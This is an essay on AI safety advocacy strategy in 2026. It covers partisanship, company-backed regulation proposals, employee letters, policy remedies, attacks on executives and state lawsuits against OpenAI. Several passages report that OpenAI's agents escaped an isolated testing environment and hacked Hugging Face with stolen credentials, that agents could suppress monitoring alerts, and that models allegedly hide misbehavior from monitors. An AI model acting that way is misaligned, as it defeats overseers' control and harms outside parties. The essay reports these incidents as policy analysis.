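Many advocates fear that a campaign against AI companies would make AI safety as partisan as climate change, which one party takes seriously and the other dismisses. The LessWrong essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* makes this argument at length. It attributes the partisan divide over climate partly to fossil fuel companies, which spent decades and billions of dollars persuading people that climate was a left-wing hobby, and partly to the proposed solutions, which happened to resemble what the left already wanted. It adds that activists then deepened the divide by taking positions on many unrelated issues, which confirmed conservatives' suspicion that climate was part of a package of left-wing causes.

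The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. To protect it, the essay recommends that safety advocates stay silent on everything except AI. It suggests that an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth should not post about zoning reform in her spare time, because people will wonder how serious the asteroid can be. The Anti-Saloon League similarly campaigned only against alcohol.

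Staying silent on other subjects, such as immigration, can solve only part of the problem, because safety advocates must still ask the government to restrain some of the richest companies on Earth. The essay admits that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing. A campaign that also portrays the owners as greedy billionaires would sound even more left-wing, at least while those billionaires are friendly with a Republican president.

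Readers of the essay disagreed about whether that would be a loss. One wanted an open alliance with the left, which is suspicious of commercial motives. This reader thought that safety-minded people with more of that suspicion would not have gone to work for AI companies and become "enablers" of the race. Another replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous. The second reader also thought that Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn could be persuaded, and that their party's support was essential while it held power.

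The November election weakened that last argument, but it still has some force because Trump keeps his veto. The description of the left also looks too sweeping, since Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because he thinks it could be powerful.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Campaigners against "the AI companies" have to explain why some of those companies are asking for laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power over the pace of development, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

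*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Yet Brockman was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. A person can support a national limit on superintelligence and few rules on anything else, but voters can hardly be expected to know which side OpenAI is on.

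David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its favor. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $60 million would spend half. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had also noted that startups would find a complex certification process much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would.

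Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. The cigarette makers' 1997 offer, by contrast, depended on protection from lawsuits. The waiting period also isn't a fixed cost, and a startup selling small custom models would lose nothing from it.

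Anthropic would still gain something from a rule that slowed everyone. If it is six months ahead and every company has to wait 90 days, it keeps that lead. Discussing Amodei's earlier essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. So a critic who wants more regulation and an official who wants less can both use Anthropic's self-interest to argue against its proposals.

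Sacks's charge is itself a corporate villain frame. He accuses a named company of a deliberate scheme that harms startups, but he uses the charge to argue for leaving the industry alone. Campaigners who teach conservatives to distrust everything AI companies want may be preparing them to believe Sacks. Republicans in the White House also had a partisan reason to distrust the company. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris. The charge probably matters more to Republican officials than to voters, most of whom have never heard of Amodei.

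Defenders of the frame can reply that companies ask for rules because they are under attack, as Philip Morris did. They may also doubt that asking politely works better. VandeHei and Allen point out that Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September and Altman agreed within hours, but there was still no new law eleven weeks later.

### What hostility could cost inside the companies

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI itself endorsed the effort.

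Employees of AI companies are useful allies for campaigners because a senator can't dismiss the people who build the technology as ignorant of it as easily as a protester. If campaigners call everyone at these companies a villain, some employees may decide they have to defend their employer.

The statement's timing makes this seem less likely. Employees signed it a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when hostility toward the company was high. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful new models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also organized Guardrails Alliance, which attacks "AI billionaires" in its appeals for donations, so they seem able to distinguish attacks on the owners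 from attacks on themselves.

The support is also weaker than the number of names suggests. The statement asked for the ability to slow down later, which an employee or a company can endorse without giving up anything now.

A more serious drawback may be that AI companies disclose less. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the company's publications. OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Seeing such reports quoted in a lawsuit gives a company a reason to publish less. Purdue's and Meta's opponents had less of this problem because most of their best evidence was material the companies had tried to keep private. A law requiring companies to report such findings would reduce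 the danger, but until Congress passes one, campaigners depend partly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### Three penalties for the same company

Anger at a company is not enough for a legislature to decide what to do about it. We can test three popular remedies by asking what each would have done in OpenAI's July incident. The company's agents escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

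Breaking up the large companies would not have stopped the agents, and it might make the next incident more likely. AI companies are already in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it, because each risks falling behind if it slows down alone. More companies would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. If four companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 19%. Splitting each company in two would raise that to about 34% if the new companies each carried the same 5% risk.

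That calculation assumes that the smaller companies would be as dangerous as the big ones. If they could no longer afford the largest models, and the chance of catastrophe from each fell below about 2.5%, the breakup would make everyone safer. It would also divide power among more owners, which is a sensible defense against AI giving a few people dictatorial power. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that if AI killed everyone, such a concentration of power would most likely come first.

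At the end of 2025, Sanders proposed halting the construction of data centers (Fortune, 2026). This would not have stopped the agents either, because they ran on computers that OpenAI already had. A national halt would slow the growth in computing power that companies use to train larger models, but the delay would reduce the risk only if someone used it to make the models safer. It would also delay computing capacity unrelated to frontier AI. People in the industry complain that moratoriums just push construction into other countries (jasmi.news).

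Safety testing is the only one of the three aimed at dangerous models, but simply requiring tests would have failed too, because the agents escaped during a test. A useful law would have to specify how securely companies must run the tests, who checks, and what happens to a model that fails. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehavior from monitors, so a model might pass a test it should fail. Even a perfect testing law would do nothing about electricity bills or lost jobs, which many people joined the coalition to fix.

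John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, accepts this mismatch as necessary to build support. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. The danger is that the coalition never moves beyond these intermediate goals. Voters in Ohio could ban a data center themselves in November, but a local ballot in Piqua could not have created a national testing agency.

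### Violence against executives and officials

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over gunshots at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first man. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

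A few days before, Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson had woken to 13 gunshots at his home and found a note at his door that read "NO DATA CENTERS". He had recently approved a data center in his district, jasmi.news reports. By September, other local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026).

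The note leaves little doubt about what the Indianapolis gunman wanted, but less is known about the two people arrested over the shots at Altman's house. The man accused of the firebombing had written online about extinction and had called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with children's lives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July.

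PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Most AI safety writers, including some of Altman's harshest critics, also condemned it. But many people on Instagram and Reddit joked about the attack or praised it, some under their full names.

Campaigners had reason to worry about their language before April. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

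The accused man's writings both name a villain and predict extinction, so it's hard to say which contributed more to what he is accused of, if either did. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may act on that belief without also thinking its chief executive is greedy, so warnings about AI could still do harm without the corporate villain frame.

Transformer argues that organized politics makes violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do, and that decades of climate activism did not put oil executives in proportionate danger. The comparison is fair, but most climate campaigners describe damage that builds up over decades, whereas some AI safety advocates say that everyone could die within a few years. An unstable person may think the shorter deadline justifies more extreme action. Campaigners can at least direct their accusations at decisions that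 a court or legislature could reverse, and leave out executives' characters and homes.

### Narrower targets

California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses one company of specific conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices.

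Bonta is a Democrat, but the first state to sue OpenAI was Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican. Uthmeier sued in June 2026, accusing the company and Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while suppressing internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). By the time California filed, at least eight states were already suing over harm from the chatbot. Bonta and Uthmeier both say that OpenAI hid what it knew.

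OpenAI replied to California that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The complaint is reasonable on grounds of fairness and stronger on grounds of safety, since an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to repeat its mistakes. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, as they did with opioids and cigarettes. Bonta has partly avoided this problem by claiming that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", which lets him ask for protection against future harm as well as a remedy for the July attack. If a judge accepts the claim, other states will probably copy it.

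Campaigners could instead oppose a practice wherever it occurs, such as using a new model to build its successor before anyone outside the company has examined it. OpenAI could not complain of being singled out, and employees could support the campaign without denouncing their employer. Anthropic could support it too, which would help persuade some legislators but put off those who agree with Sacks. But if supporters of the villain frame are right that people are moved by having a specific opponent, a campaign against a practice will attract fewer of them.

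The industry's political spending is a more familiar target. Voters don't need to understand AI to dislike a company that spends money to elect the people who regulate it. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that during the 2026 campaign, more than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign staff asked their party's leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. Republicans could make the same demand of their own leaders. But the groups that attacked AI money in 2026 aimed mostly at Republicans, so conservative voters had little reason to think these groups objected to the money rather than the party.

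Naming AI companies as the adversary is particularly awkward for AI safety advocates because Anthropic's money, through Public First, also helped candidates who want strict rules. If advocates object to all money from AI companies, they have to refuse that money as well. If they object only to money spent against regulation, their real objection is to the policy it supports, and they will have to persuade conservatives that regulation is the better policy.
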